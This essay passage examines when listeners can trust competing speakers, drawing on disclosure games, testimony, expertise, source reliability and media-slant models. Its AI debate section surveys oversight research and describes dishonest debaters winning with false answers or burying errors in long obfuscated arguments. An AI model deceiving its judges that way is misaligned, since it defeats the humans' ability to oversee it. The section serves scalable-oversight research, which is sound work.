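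The players in that experiment knew that the other player had the number and wanted a high guess, but someone reading a leaflet may not notice that a figure is missing. Outside the laboratory, the economists Alexander Brown, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo studied films that distributors had withheld from critics before release (*To Review or Not to Review?*, 2012). These films were worse than average but earned more at the American box office than comparable films that critics had seen, so audiences evidently did not treat the missing reviews as a warning.

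Feedback improved the guesses in the laboratory, but voters who decide on a town's speed limit once get hardly any. So unravelling probably protects voters much less than it protects professional buyers who deal with the same kinds of sellers every week.

### Rival speakers

Competition offers a way around this, because a rival can reveal what the other side has left out. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) examined the conventional belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts. They assumed, as in the unravelling argument, that the parties can hide facts but not invent them.

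A sophisticated listener who knows what the speakers want and what kind of information they hold may not need competition between them, because it is enough to be sceptical when they stay silent. Competition is generally not enough for a naive or poorly informed listener, but it can be if the speakers' interests are sufficiently opposed. As Gentzkow and Kamenica state the condition, everything comes out if, whatever the truth is, at least one speaker wants it known.

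Suppose there are ten relevant findings of equal weight, and six of them favour the lower limit. A credulous resident counts the findings in print. If the resident reads only the leaflet against the lower limit, they see four findings against it and none for it. Reading both leaflets shows them all ten, and they reach the right conclusion without thinking about motives.

This is probably the best formal support for the marketplace of ideas, and it shows what the market has to provide. The findings must be checkable, or the losing side will make some up. Each finding must be useful to at least one writer, who must have it and be able to get it to the resident. If the campaign for the lower limit can afford to track down only three of its six findings, the resident will see four findings against the lower limit and three for it, even though the full set favors it six to four.

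Rivals can also share an interest in withholding information. The two campaigns disagree sharply about the speed limit, but both might want the county to resurface the road at public expense. Neither would then mention the cost, which is the fact a taxpayer would most like to know. Two political parties that rely on the same donors, or two newspapers with the same advertisers, may leave out information for similar reasons. Adding another speaker helps only if that speaker gains from mentioning what the others leave out.

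Rivalry between speakers still helps when nobody can check their claims, though it helps less. *A Model of Expertise* (2001), by the economists Vijay Krishna and John Morgan, studies this case with a decision maker who consults two biased experts one after the other. If both experts lean the same way, the decision maker gains nothing from consulting both. If they lean in opposite directions, consulting both is always worthwhile, though one statement from each does not reveal everything they know. Full revelation becomes possible if the debate is long enough for one expert to rebut the other. So a second engineer helps if she prefers cycling, but not if she likes driving as the first one does. Letting the two engineers reply to each other may help more than having each publish a separate leaflet.

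In *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, Battaglini (2002) found a different way to get the truth from biased advisers when a decision has several parts. Suppose the town has to choose a speed limit and a number of pedestrian crossings. A motoring club wants a higher limit than the residents do but agrees with them about crossings, while a building firm wants more crossings but agrees about the limit. The residents should ask the club about crossings and the firm about the limit, since neither has a reason to lie where it agrees with them.

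Real advisers' interests rarely divide this neatly. Battaglini showed that the residents can usually find some combination of the two questions on which a given adviser's interests match their own, and ask about that. The residents can then learn everything the advisers know in almost all cases, however large the conflict of interest, provided that the advisers' biases do not lie along the same line. But the residents would have to know exactly how each adviser is biased, and both advisers would have to know the facts. Residents who receive two anonymous leaflets don't know how the writers are biased or whether they know the facts.

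In all these models the speakers already have their information, but Gentzkow and Kamenica also studied speakers who decide what to investigate and must publish what they find. If two speakers have exactly opposite interests, one loses whatever the other gains from the listener's remaining doubt. The loser can remove that doubt by commissioning a more thorough study, so under fairly general conditions the whole truth comes out. When the speakers' interests are less opposed, more competition tends to bring out more information, though it can also bring out different information that serves the listener less well.

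This assumes that speakers can investigate as thoroughly as they like and cannot hide what they find. Navin Kartik, Frances Xu Lee and Wing Suen relaxed both assumptions in *Investment in Concealable Information by Biased Experts* (2017). In their model, research costs money and experts can conceal their findings. When one expert investigates more, the other may investigate less, so a decision maker may be better off consulting one biased expert than two, even if the two are biased in opposite directions.

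The results also weaken when speakers can lie but lose something by lying, which describes most public speech. Two well-informed rivals still reveal everything in some equilibria, but these require a listener who hears something unexpected to hold the odd belief that a speaker has deliberately acted against their own interests. If we rule out such beliefs, the listener learns only part of the truth, and some lies persuade.

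### AI debate

Most of these results are theorems about perfectly rational people, but AI safety researchers have since built a close approximation to the situation and measured what happens. *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at the AI company OpenAI, proposed a way for people to supervise AI systems that know much more than they do. Two systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a human judge who has no reason to trust either one rewards the winner. The proposal relies on the hope that telling a convincing lie is harder than exposing one.

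Part of the argument is mathematical. Suppose a claim rests on ten smaller claims, each of those on ten more, and so on through six levels. The full argument then has a million basic steps, far too many for a judge to read. But if the claim is false, at least one of the ten claims beneath it must be false. The honest debater picks out a false one, and the debaters argue about that next. After six such choices, the judge has to check only one basic step. In complexity theory, a judge who can do only quick calculations can check a single adviser's answer if it comes with a short proof. Problems of this kind form the class NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took. Most experts assume that the two classes differ, in which case PSPACE is much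 larger.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only a few pixels of each image. Two debaters who saw the whole image argued for different digits by taking turns revealing pixels, which they could select but not falsify. The judge identified 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels and 88.9% from six pixels chosen by the debaters. This is almost exactly the situation Milgrom and Roberts described, in which opposed speakers have equal access to checkable facts.

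Later experiments used written texts. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues had people argue about questions on a long story that the judges could not read in full. The judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing from a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer in half the cases. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time after the debates and 60% of the time without them, while judges that were weaker language models improved from 48% to 76%. When the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, the judges became more accurate, so persuasive skill helped the truthful side more.

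The judges in Khan's experiment could not read the story, but a tool marked every quotation that really appeared in it. The debaters could be selective and misleading, but they could not pass off an invented quotation as genuine. This probably explains much of the experiment's success, though not every experiment with quotations has worked. Alicia Parrish and colleagues reported in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) that short written arguments and replies, with passages quoted from the text, did not make human judges more accurate.

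Results have been less encouraging when the arguments do not rest on a text. Zachary Kenton and colleagues, in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), tested debate on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and logic. Debate beat a single adviser throughout, but it clearly beat letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters had a text that the judge had not seen. On other tasks, that comparison gave mixed results. Mahak Agarwal and Divyam Khanna, in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025), had one small model defend a true answer to a general-knowledge question and another defend a false one. The model acting as judge often chose the false answer, often with high confidence.

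People also bring their own opinions to a debate. Salman Rahman and colleagues, in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), recruited judges with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 and asked them to assess factual claims about it. Judges who heard two AI systems argue opposite sides were about 10% more accurate than those who heard only one system. The gain was about 15% for judges with mainstream views but only about 5% for sceptics, whose prior beliefs favoured the wrong answers.

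In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), María Victoria Carro and colleagues first recorded which side of a subjective question each model favoured when nobody had assigned it a position. The models persuaded judges more often when they defended that side, but in direct comparisons, their arguments for the other side received higher marks for quality. An assigned opponent may therefore provide good arguments, as Mill's devil's advocate was supposed to, and still lose more often than it should.

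### Arguments too long to check

The mathematical case for debate depends on the honest side always being able to find the false step. *Debate Update: Obfuscated Arguments Problem* (2020), by Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, describes how this can fail. In their experiments with human debaters, a dishonest debater could build a long argument from plausible steps, at least one of which had to be wrong, without either debater knowing which. If an argument has a thousand steps and one hidden error, an honest debater who picks a step to attack has a one in a thousand chance of hitting the error. The honest debater can say that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument of the same length, so the judge cannot tell the two cases apart.

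This is a failure of access to the facts. The speakers' interests are completely opposed and every step can be checked, but the speaker who would gain from revealing the error has not found it. Something similar happens in politics when a campaign publishes a three-hundred-page report a week before the vote, leaving opponents little time to find its errors.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a way to reduce the problem. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, states how probable each smaller claim is, without having to find the false one. The prover then picks a probability to dispute, says whether it is too high or too low, and the process repeats on that claim. If there may be an error somewhere among a thousand steps, the estimator can lower its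 probability for each step slightly, and a prover that cannot locate the error cannot show that any one of these estimates is mistaken. The paper proves that an honest debater can win under these rules without needing much more computing power than a dishonest one.

In *Debate is Efficient with Your Time* (2026), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues proved that the amount of a debate the judge has to read grows extremely slowly with the size of the problem. If a circuit with a million logic gates could compute the answer, the judge needs to inspect at most about 23 bits of the debate, less than the information in five random letters. This result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so it does not remove the problem of hidden errors. But it suggests that listeners' limited time is less of an obstacle than it seems, as long as someone capable is looking for mistakes on their behalf.

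The 2025 proof about provers and estimators also requires the argument to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its steps must not change the conclusion. A claim supported by several separate lines of evidence may meet this condition, but a long chain of reasoning in which every step has to hold may not. An honest debater who relies on such a chain can therefore lose even when the conclusion is true.

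## When should a listener believe a speaker? Testimony, expertise and argument

The economists' models mostly assume that listeners know what each speaker wants and what each could know. Philosophers have long asked the more basic question of whether anyone needs a special reason to believe what another person says.

In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), David Hume argued that people rely on testimony only because experience has taught them that reports usually match the facts, so a report deserves as much belief as that experience supports. He thought listeners should be suspicious when witnesses contradict one another, are few or of doubtful character, have an interest in what they claim, or speak hesitantly or too vehemently. By these criteria, a voter who receives two contradictory leaflets has reason to be suspicious of both, because they disagree and each writer probably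 has an interest in the vote.

Thomas Reid took the opposite view in *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764). He held that people are naturally inclined to tell the truth and to believe what they hear. He argued that small children believe almost everything they are told and learn from experience whom to doubt. If trust came from experience, they would start out sceptical and grow more trusting as the evidence mounted. Reid added that most people could not find reasons to believe a thousandth of what others tell them.

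The philosopher Tyler Burge has defended a modern version of Reid's position. According to Goldman's *Experts* (2001), Burge holds that people are entitled to accept what they hear and understand unless they have stronger reasons not to. Goldman suspects that philosophers gave up on Hume too quickly. Adults mostly talk to small children about things both can see, such as a cat or a toy, so a child may gather good evidence early on that speakers know what they are talking about.

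The resident does not have to settle this dispute, because a default of trust supports both leaflets equally and they cannot both be right. Evidence about the speaker can also easily override default trust. Goldman imagines someone resting in a parked car with closed eyes while a voice nearby describes the passing traffic. The listener may reasonably believe the voice, but not after looking up and seeing that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. Reid himself thought that nobody lies without some temptation. A close vote gives campaigners a temptation to lie, so his default suits them less well than it suits a stranger giving directions.

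### Choosing between experts

Suppose now that a different qualified traffic engineer has signed each leaflet. The resident can't repeat either engineer's analysis. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that this kind of dependence on experts is unavoidable, even for scientists. One of his examples was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have carried out the whole experiment alone. He concluded that deferring to an expert is often more rational than thinking a question through for oneself, but he later described this trust as at least partly blind.

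Goldman agrees that a novice usually lacks the expert's reasons, but replies that the novice may have other reasons to think one expert is better placed than another. He lists five kinds of evidence a novice could use: the experts' arguments, credentials, interests and track records, and the agreement of other experts.

Arguments help less than one might hope, because many of their premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot tell whether they are true. For example, an unusually bad year for accidents tends to be followed by a better one whatever the council does, and the resident is unlikely to know whether an engineer has allowed for this correctly. But the resident can watch the engineers debate. If one answers every objection and the other never does, Goldman thinks that is some evidence that the first has greater expertise. He is more doubtful about speed and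 polish, since debaters can practise them. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer's warning that a confident manner is an especially poor guide to expertise where people pay well for it, as they do in court.

A degree or professional licence, like the approval of Milton's licenser, is only as reliable as the judgment of whoever granted it. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who found that the mental health professions had many credentials but surprisingly little proven expertise.

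Interests are easier to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A novice who reads only company-sponsored research will therefore see few unfavourable conclusions. The gap does not show which reports were wrong, because companies may choose to study their most promising drugs. Knowing the experts' interests is less useful when both have something to gain, or when a whole profession exaggerates its results to attract funding, since even its critics may then share the bias.

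Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of whether to believe an expert. A novice who could not judge an expert's answer when it was given can sometimes check it later, because a question can be esoteric at one time and easy at another. Hardly anyone can work out now whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone in the street there on that day will be able to see. Someone who can't repair an air conditioner can still tell when a mechanic has repaired it. Repeated success is hard to achieve by luck, and experts with proven records can vouch for people they have trained.

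This works less well for the speed limit itself, because residents never see how the rejected limit would have worked, but they could check whether an engineer's past forecasts of traffic or journey times came true. Jurors usually cannot check even the past forecasts of the experts who testify to them.

Goldman called his own conclusion "decidedly mixed". *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic, and argues that novices who try to settle experts' disputes will not reliably reach better justified judgments. Even on Goldman's view, the signatures matter a great deal, because without them the resident has no credentials, interests or track records to examine, only the arguments and other people's opinions.

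### When agreement counts

Agreement is the evidence that listeners can most easily find and most easily misread. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann offered a simple way to measure it in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). In their model, a speaker is reliable with probability *r*, and a reliable speaker always reports the truth. An unreliable speaker asserts the claim with probability *a*, whatever the facts are. The likelihood ratio of one assertion is therefore

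(*r* + (1 − *r*)*a*) ÷ ((1 − *r*)*a*).

The first part is the chance of hearing the claim if it is true, and the second is the chance if it is false. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020) explain in *Formal models of source reliability* that the randomness stands for the listener's ignorance of how an unreliable speaker arrives at a claim, since real speakers do not choose what to say at random. The table starts from even odds and sets *a* at 0.5.

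| Who asserts the claim | Likelihood ratio | Probability that it is true |
|---|---|---|
| One speaker, *r* = 0.6 | 4 | 0.80 |
| One speaker, *r* = 0.1 | 1.22 | 0.55 |
| Five independent speakers, *r* = 0.1 each | 2.73 | 0.73 |
| Five accounts run by one operator, *r* = 0.1 | 1.22 | 0.55 |

Seven independent strangers with *r* = 0.1 provide about as much evidence as one speaker with *r* = 0.6. People can therefore still learn from a market with very little trust if enough speakers are independent. But if one operator runs five accounts, the other four add no evidence beyond the first, and AI has made much larger fake crowds cheap to run.

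Goldman proved more generally that, once one expert has asserted a claim, a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if the second is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. A guru's blind follower agrees in both cases, so the ratio of the two probabilities is 1 and the agreement adds no evidence. The ratio is also 1 for a follower who repeats 80% of the guru's claims, with the same chance of repeating a true claim as a false one.

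The second expert does not have to work separately, though, for their agreement to count as evidence. An engineer who checks a colleague's reports for mistakes might endorse every correct one but only half of the incorrect ones. An endorsement is then twice as likely for a correct report as for an incorrect one, a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ 0.5, or 2. Goldman concludes that a small group can outweigh a larger one. He would not advise a novice to side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists, because he thinks creationists depend more on a few leaders.

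In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that Goldman's formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption, and that agreement between people who are not independent can sometimes add evidence. This could happen when followers have good reasons for choosing their leader. If ten engineers defer to a colleague whose past work they have examined, their deference is some evidence of the colleague's quality. In Goldman's terms, such followers are more likely to repeat a true claim than a false one, because they tend to choose leaders who are right. The resident therefore needs to know how people came to agree as well as how many agree.

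A report can also change how reliable its speaker seems. Suppose the resident gives a claim a 30% chance of being true and the speaker a 60% chance of being reliable. When the speaker asserts the claim, its probability in the model rises to 63%, but the speaker's reliability falls to 47% because the claim was implausible. If a second speaker who also started at 60% independently agrees, the first speaker's reliability rises to 65%, and a third brings it to 72%. *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision* (Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, 2020) found the same fall and recovery in people's judgments. Participants lowered their estimates again when they learned that the sources shared a background, such as training at the same poor school. So people do seem to understand dependence when someone points it out, but they get no such warning when one hidden operator runs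 a crowd of accounts.

### Can an argument make its author irrelevant?

A marketplace of ideas among strangers might still work well if a good enough argument made its author's standing irrelevant. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI and rationality, defended a version of this in his essay *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007). He compares a famous geologist with a teenage delinquent, each of whom makes a surprising claim about rocks. A listener who hears only the claims should believe the geologist. But if both then give full and equally good technical arguments, and the references check out, the geologist has little advantage left.

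Yudkowsky explains this as a causal chain. The truth of a claim tends to produce good arguments for it, and good arguments tend to persuade experts. An expert's opinion is therefore evidence that good arguments exist. Someone who already has the arguments learns nothing further from the opinion:

P(true | argument and expert's opinion) = P(true | argument)

Statisticians say that the argument "screens off" the opinion. Similarly, dark clouds are a sign that the grass will be wet because they bring rain, but someone who already sees the rain learns nothing more about the grass from the clouds.

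The equation holds only if the listener can follow the argument and the argument contains everything that led the expert to the conclusion, including intuitions that may have taken thirty years to acquire. The expert must also know of no counter-evidence that the listener has missed. Yudkowsky concedes that these conditions never hold completely. He would give a statement about probability slightly more credence if it came from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, an authority on the subject, than if he made it himself. But he also reports a small error in one of Jaynes's books, which anyone who knows the algebra can confirm.

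A short mathematical proof comes close to meeting the conditions, but a leaflet rarely does. Suppose its writer argues that injuries fell by a fifth in the neighbouring town, that nothing else changed there that year, and that the lower limit must therefore have worked. The resident can judge this reasoning without knowing who wrote it, and so doesn't have to trust the writer's judgment. But the two premises are still testimony, and if the writer invented them, even good reasoning from them doesn't support the conclusion. The resident has to either trust the writer about the premises or check them independently.

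### True evidence, chosen by an advocate

Even checking the facts is not always enough. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or weighted to land heads 75% of the time. An advocate who wants people to believe it is weighted flips it ten times. Whenever at least five flips land heads, the advocate shows the audience five heads and hides the other flips. A camera proves every flip shown is real.

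A naive listener compares the chances of getting five heads in five flips, which are 0.75⁵ for the weighted coin and 0.5⁵ for the fair one. This gives odds of 7.6 to 1, or an 88% probability, that the coin is weighted. But the listener should compare the chances that the advocate would have at least five heads to show from ten flips, which are about 98% for a weighted coin and 62% for a fair one. The correct odds are only about 1.6 to 1, or 61%.

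If a neutral witness had shown the first five flips and all were heads, 7.6 to 1 would have been right, even though the audience would have seen the same evidence. So the speaker's motive still matters after the listener has verified every fact, because it affects which facts the listener sees. This limits Yudkowsky's claim, and arguably applies his own condition about missing counter-evidence.

The number of flips matters too. If the advocate had made twenty, even a fair coin would have given five heads more than 99% of the time, so the audience would learn almost nothing from seeing them. A campaign that can search hundreds of streets for favourable figures is in much the same position. This is also a reason for care when an AI system argues by presenting many facts. But if the audience knows that the advocate made only ten flips and is showing nothing, the odds are about 19 to 1 that the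 coin is fair. The same inference from silence leads to unravelling.

Real propaganda often works this way. Weatherall and O'Connor (2023), in *Fake News!*, describe how industries have persuaded the public with genuine studies by honest scientists. Because scientific evidence is statistical, some studies will point to the wrong conclusion by chance, and a company can publicise those. It can also fund researchers whose methods are more likely to give the results it wants. A campaigner who says that *The Lancet*, a respected medical journal, published an article linking vaccines to autism is telling the truth but leaving out that the journal retracted it in 2010 and that hundreds of later studies found no link. Weatherall and O'Connor add that nobody has to intend the deception. Science journalists can also mislead readers by reporting only the most extreme findings.

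### How people combine the argument and the source

In theory, distrust should reduce the effect of good evidence more than that of poor evidence, because poor evidence has little effect anyway. It should also limit how far a speaker can persuade a listener. With *r* = 0.6 and *a* = 0.5, a speaker's report can't raise a listener's confidence from 50% to more than 80%, however strong the reported evidence would be if it were real.

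In *Argument Content and Argument Source*, Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009) tested whether people reason in this way. In their first experiment, 97 sixth-form students in South Wales read short dialogues. In one, a character says that a drug is safe because either one experiment or fifty found no side effects. He has read this either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email from an address at "excitingnews". The students rated how convinced the other character should be. Both the amount of evidence and the source affected the ratings, and fifty experiments reported in *Science* were more convincing than the two separate effects would suggest.

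The second experiment measured changes in people's own beliefs. The researchers asked 120 students whether an energy drink called Fizz would give them more energy, then asked again after they had read a message from either a consumer watchdog or the same kind of circular email. The strongest message cited ingredients and independent tests, a weaker one quoted athletes, and the weakest mostly praised the bubbles. The watchdog was significantly more persuasive than the email only when the message quoted athletes.

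The strongest message consisted mainly of claims the students could not check, such as a 6% improvement in athletes' speed over 200 metres. Those claims were only as trustworthy as the email itself, so the result is weak support for the idea that a strong argument makes its author irrelevant. Hahn and colleagues regard the results as consistent with Bayesian reasoning, partly because a better source can add less to a message that is already convincing. With only 20 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect of the source. Still, an unknown sender seems to have become considerably more persuasive by mentioning tests that the students could not verify.

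### How distrust can drive reasonable people apart

When listeners know nothing about a speaker, they often judge the speaker by whether the message fits what they already believe. This is sensible up to a point, since someone who insists that the Moon landings were faked has given people a reason to doubt their other claims. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) found that people do revise their view of a source in this way. But this habit can also turn a modest disagreement into a large one.

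Two hypothetical neighbours read the same two newspapers. One thinks it 80% likely that the lower limit reduces injuries, and the other thinks it 20% likely. Both initially give each paper a 60% chance of being reliable. Every day the *Courier* reports that the limit works and the *Herald* reports that it does not. After reading both papers, each neighbour uses the Bovens and Hartmann model with *a* = 0.5 to update their belief about the limit and their trust in each paper, then starts the next day from the new figures.

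On the first day the two reports cancel out, so neither neighbour's belief about the limit changes. But the first neighbour now gives the *Courier* a 71% chance of being reliable and the *Herald* 38%, and the other neighbour does the reverse. On the second day, each gives more weight to the paper they now trust more, and their beliefs about the limit move to 91% and 9%. On the third day they reach 98% and 2%, although neither neighbour has misread anything or ignored the other side.

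But each neighbour makes a subtle mistake by using a belief to judge the papers and then using that judgment to strengthen the same belief. Someone who remembered every report and reassessed them all together would stay at 80% or 20%, so even perfect reasoners in this example would never come to agree. Merdes and colleagues point out that updating step by step can give evidence too much or too little weight and make the outcome depend on the order in which reports arrive. They also think step-by-step updating is largely unavoidable, because nobody can foresee every future report or recalculate everything after each one.

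Henderson and Gebharter, in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*, show that people who start with the same opinion on a question can diverge just because they start with different opinions about the sources. If both neighbours start at even odds on the speed limit, but one gives the *Courier* a 60% chance of being reliable and the *Herald* 10%, while the other does the reverse, then one day's papers will move their estimates to 77% and 23%.

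The philosopher Erik Olsson built a similar model in which a listener can also conclude that a speaker tends to say the opposite of the truth. In his simulations of whole groups, people who discounted testimony from those with very different opinions could split into opposing camps. Sharing evidence instead of opinions does not necessarily prevent this. *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) models a community of scientists who keep gathering evidence and share all of it, but treat results as less certain when they come from colleagues with different beliefs. The community can polarise, and its beliefs are then typically less accurate.

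These models show what can happen, not how often it does. They are still a problem for the marketplace of ideas, because its defenders can no longer use the usual excuse that polarised people must be stupid or must have refused to listen. Polarised distrust also weakens competition, because the *Herald*, like Hazlett's political journalist, gains little from careful work once half the town has stopped believing it.

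Judging speakers by one's own beliefs might be justified despite this drawback if it made people much better informed. Merdes and colleagues tested this by simulating listeners who each received ten reports from a single source. Some listeners adjusted their trust according to how well the reports fitted their beliefs, while others kept it fixed at about two-thirds. When both groups began with no information about the claim, those who adjusted their trust ended up hardly more accurate than those who didn't. Neither group could recognise a source that always lied, because they began with some trust in it and its ten false reports agreed with one another.

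The alternative is to judge a source by its track record, as Goldman recommends. The neighbours cannot easily learn which paper is right about the speed limit, but they can check whether each one gave the correct dates for last month's road closures. This is only modest evidence about the papers' political coverage, since a paper may be careful about roadworks but not about politics. However, both neighbours will get the same answer when they check the dates, whatever they think of the speed limit.

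## How real audiences judge speakers, and what the market supplies them

Most readers will never compare two newspapers' records on road closures. Psychologists have studied how people judge what they are told without such checks, and they disagree about whether people more often err by believing too much or too little.

### Vigilant, stubborn or gullible

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that people have a set of mental mechanisms that protect them from misinformation. Some assess whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning, while others compare the message with what the listener already believes. If listeners believed everything, speakers would gain by deceiving them, and listening would stop being worthwhile. The paper compares this vigilance to that of pedestrians on a crowded street, who trust one another not to collide only because everyone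 is paying some attention to everyone else.

This challenges Reid's view that people trust by default. In a later reply to a critic, *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, Sperber (2013) adds that speakers are honest largely because their listeners are vigilant. If so, a marketplace of ideas gets more honest speakers when its audience is harder to fool.

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert found evidence that people believe first and doubt later. His participants read statements such as "A Monishna is a star", supposedly about words in the Hopi language, each followed by a signal that it was true or false. When distracted during the signal, they tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues object that nobody had any reason to care what a Monishna was. Other researchers ran a similar experiment with statements like "Patrick is a good father", where it matters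 more if the statement is false, and the automatic belief disappeared.

Children start judging whether speakers are reliable at an early age. Three-year-olds prefer informants who have been right before, and four-year-olds can predict that a dishonest person will say something false. But vigilance does not guarantee accuracy. Adults judge whether a face looks trustworthy in a tenth of a second, and they are bad at detecting lies from people's behaviour, including lies told by three-year-olds.

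Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that mass persuasion mostly fails. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he agreed that it is more accurate to stereotype people as stubborn than as gullible. Research on political campaigns offers some support. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments on American general elections, and their best estimate of the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on voters' choices was zero.

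People are also stubborn when they have no political stake. In *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018) asked Americans to estimate life expectancy in eight countries, then showed them the correct answers, presented as another participant's. In the first experiment, people moved only 23% of the way towards those answers on average, so someone who guessed 60 years and saw 70 would settle on about 62.

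On one question the researchers secretly switched the labels, presenting the participant's own earlier estimate as the stranger's and an arbitrary number as the participant's. About three-quarters did not report noticing. These people still favoured the number they took to be their own, and moved only 39% of the way towards the estimate they had really made. So they were not simply relying on better reasons for their own opinion, since any such reasons would have supported the number labelled as the stranger's.

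Familiarity also seems to matter in the 39% result, because the participants had already seen the number they were now treating as advice. In a second experiment, participants had earlier given both numbers on the switched questions themselves, and the movement fell to 26%.

The main evidence against Mercier is the effect of familiarity on belief. Since the 1970s, psychologists have repeatedly found that people rate a statement as more likely to be true if they have seen it before. Lisa Fazio and colleagues showed in *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth* (2015) that this happens even when people know the statement is false. Participants who knew what a kilt was still found the claim that Scotsmen wear saris more believable after reading it twice. Kimberlee Weaver and colleagues reported in *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion from Its Familiarity* (2007) that people thought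 an opinion was more widely shared when one person had repeated it. Fake crowds exploit this mistake of treating one source as several.

The effect of repetition is usually modest, and it does not make people believe just anything. Mercier can also point out that people often do little about the strange things they say they believe. In 2016 many Americans told pollsters they believed a rumour that a Washington pizzeria was hiding a child-abuse ring. Hardly any of them tried to rescue the children, and some just left the restaurant bad reviews, though one man did go there with a rifle. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* of Mercier's book grants that people can respond to small social cues without being gullible, but objects that those cues still create opportunities for manipulation.

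### Why an honest newspaper might slant the news

Listeners who judge speakers against their own beliefs also affect what speakers say. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, showed that newspapers may slant their reports even if their readers want only the truth.

Suppose the town's readers think it 70% likely that a lower speed limit reduces injuries. An excellent newspaper is always right and an ordinary one is right 80% of the time, but readers cannot tell which kind they have. To them, an excellent paper has a 70% chance of reporting that the limit works, while an honest ordinary paper has a 62% chance (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2). A report that the limit fails therefore makes the paper seem more likely to be ordinary, just as a report of successful cold fusion would make readers doubt the paper rather than the physics.

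To protect its reputation, the ordinary paper turns some of its unwelcome findings into welcome ones, until it too reports success 70% of the time. If readers give their favoured view a probability of *θ*, and the ordinary paper's evidence is right with probability *π*, the share of unwelcome findings it misreports is

(2*θ* − 1)(1 − *π*) ÷ (*θ*(1 − *π*) + (1 − *θ*)*π*).

In this example, the figure is 21%. Readers now expect an ordinary paper to lead them to the right conclusion 78% of the time instead of 80%. They would prefer an honest paper but cannot tell which papers are honest.

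This result assumes that readers never find out who was right. The slant shrinks as they become more likely to learn the truth afterwards, and disappears once that is likely enough. Gentzkow and Shapiro note that weather forecasts show little bias and that local sports columnists do not excessively favour their own teams in their predictions. A rival newspaper can also expose a false report, so competition should reduce slant. Consistent with this, Gentzkow and Shapiro found that television coverage of the 2000 presidential race was more even-handed in more competitive markets.

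### Why competition can make slant worse

Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, reach a less hopeful conclusion by assuming that readers enjoy having their beliefs confirmed. The readers also dislike obvious slant, so a newspaper has to strike a balance. If the facts point to *d* and all the readers believe *b*, the paper's coverage will convey

(*φb* + *χd*) ÷ (*φ* + *χ*),

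where *φ* measures how much readers dislike unwelcome news and *χ* how much they dislike slant. A second paper competing for the same readers will slant its coverage in exactly the same way and charge less for it.

When readers disagree, competition can increase the slant. Suppose their beliefs are spread evenly between a 20% rise in injuries and a 20% fall, and the facts point to a 10% fall. If *φ* and *χ* are equal, a single newspaper that serves everyone slants its coverage toward the middle, no change, and conveys a 5% fall. Two rivals would slant toward a 30% rise and a 30% fall, both beyond any reader's belief, and convey a 10% rise and a 20% fall. They move this far apart because readers are less likely to switch to a cheaper paper when the two are very different, so both can charge more.

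But a conscientious reader who buys both newspapers can do better than before. Mullainathan and Shleifer assume that newspapers slant only by leaving facts out, so two opposed newspapers together supply all the facts, as the two leaflets did with their ten findings. For such a reader, the variety of opinion in a town matters more than the number of newspapers.

American newspapers seem to match their slant to their readers' politics. *What Drives Media Slant* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) compared the language of American newspapers with that of Republicans and Democrats in Congress. Readers' politics explained about a fifth of the differences in slant between papers, and the owner's identity explained much less.

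That pattern fits both models, since a newspaper might agree with its readers to please them or to seem accurate. In one case, the wish to seem accurate seems unlikely to be the reason. According to a 1938 account that Gentzkow and Shapiro quote, editors in the American South all personally opposed lynching, yet their editorials almost universally condoned it. Readers could hardly have taken an editorial against lynching as a sign that the newspaper got its facts wrong, so the editors probably feared offending the people who bought their papers.

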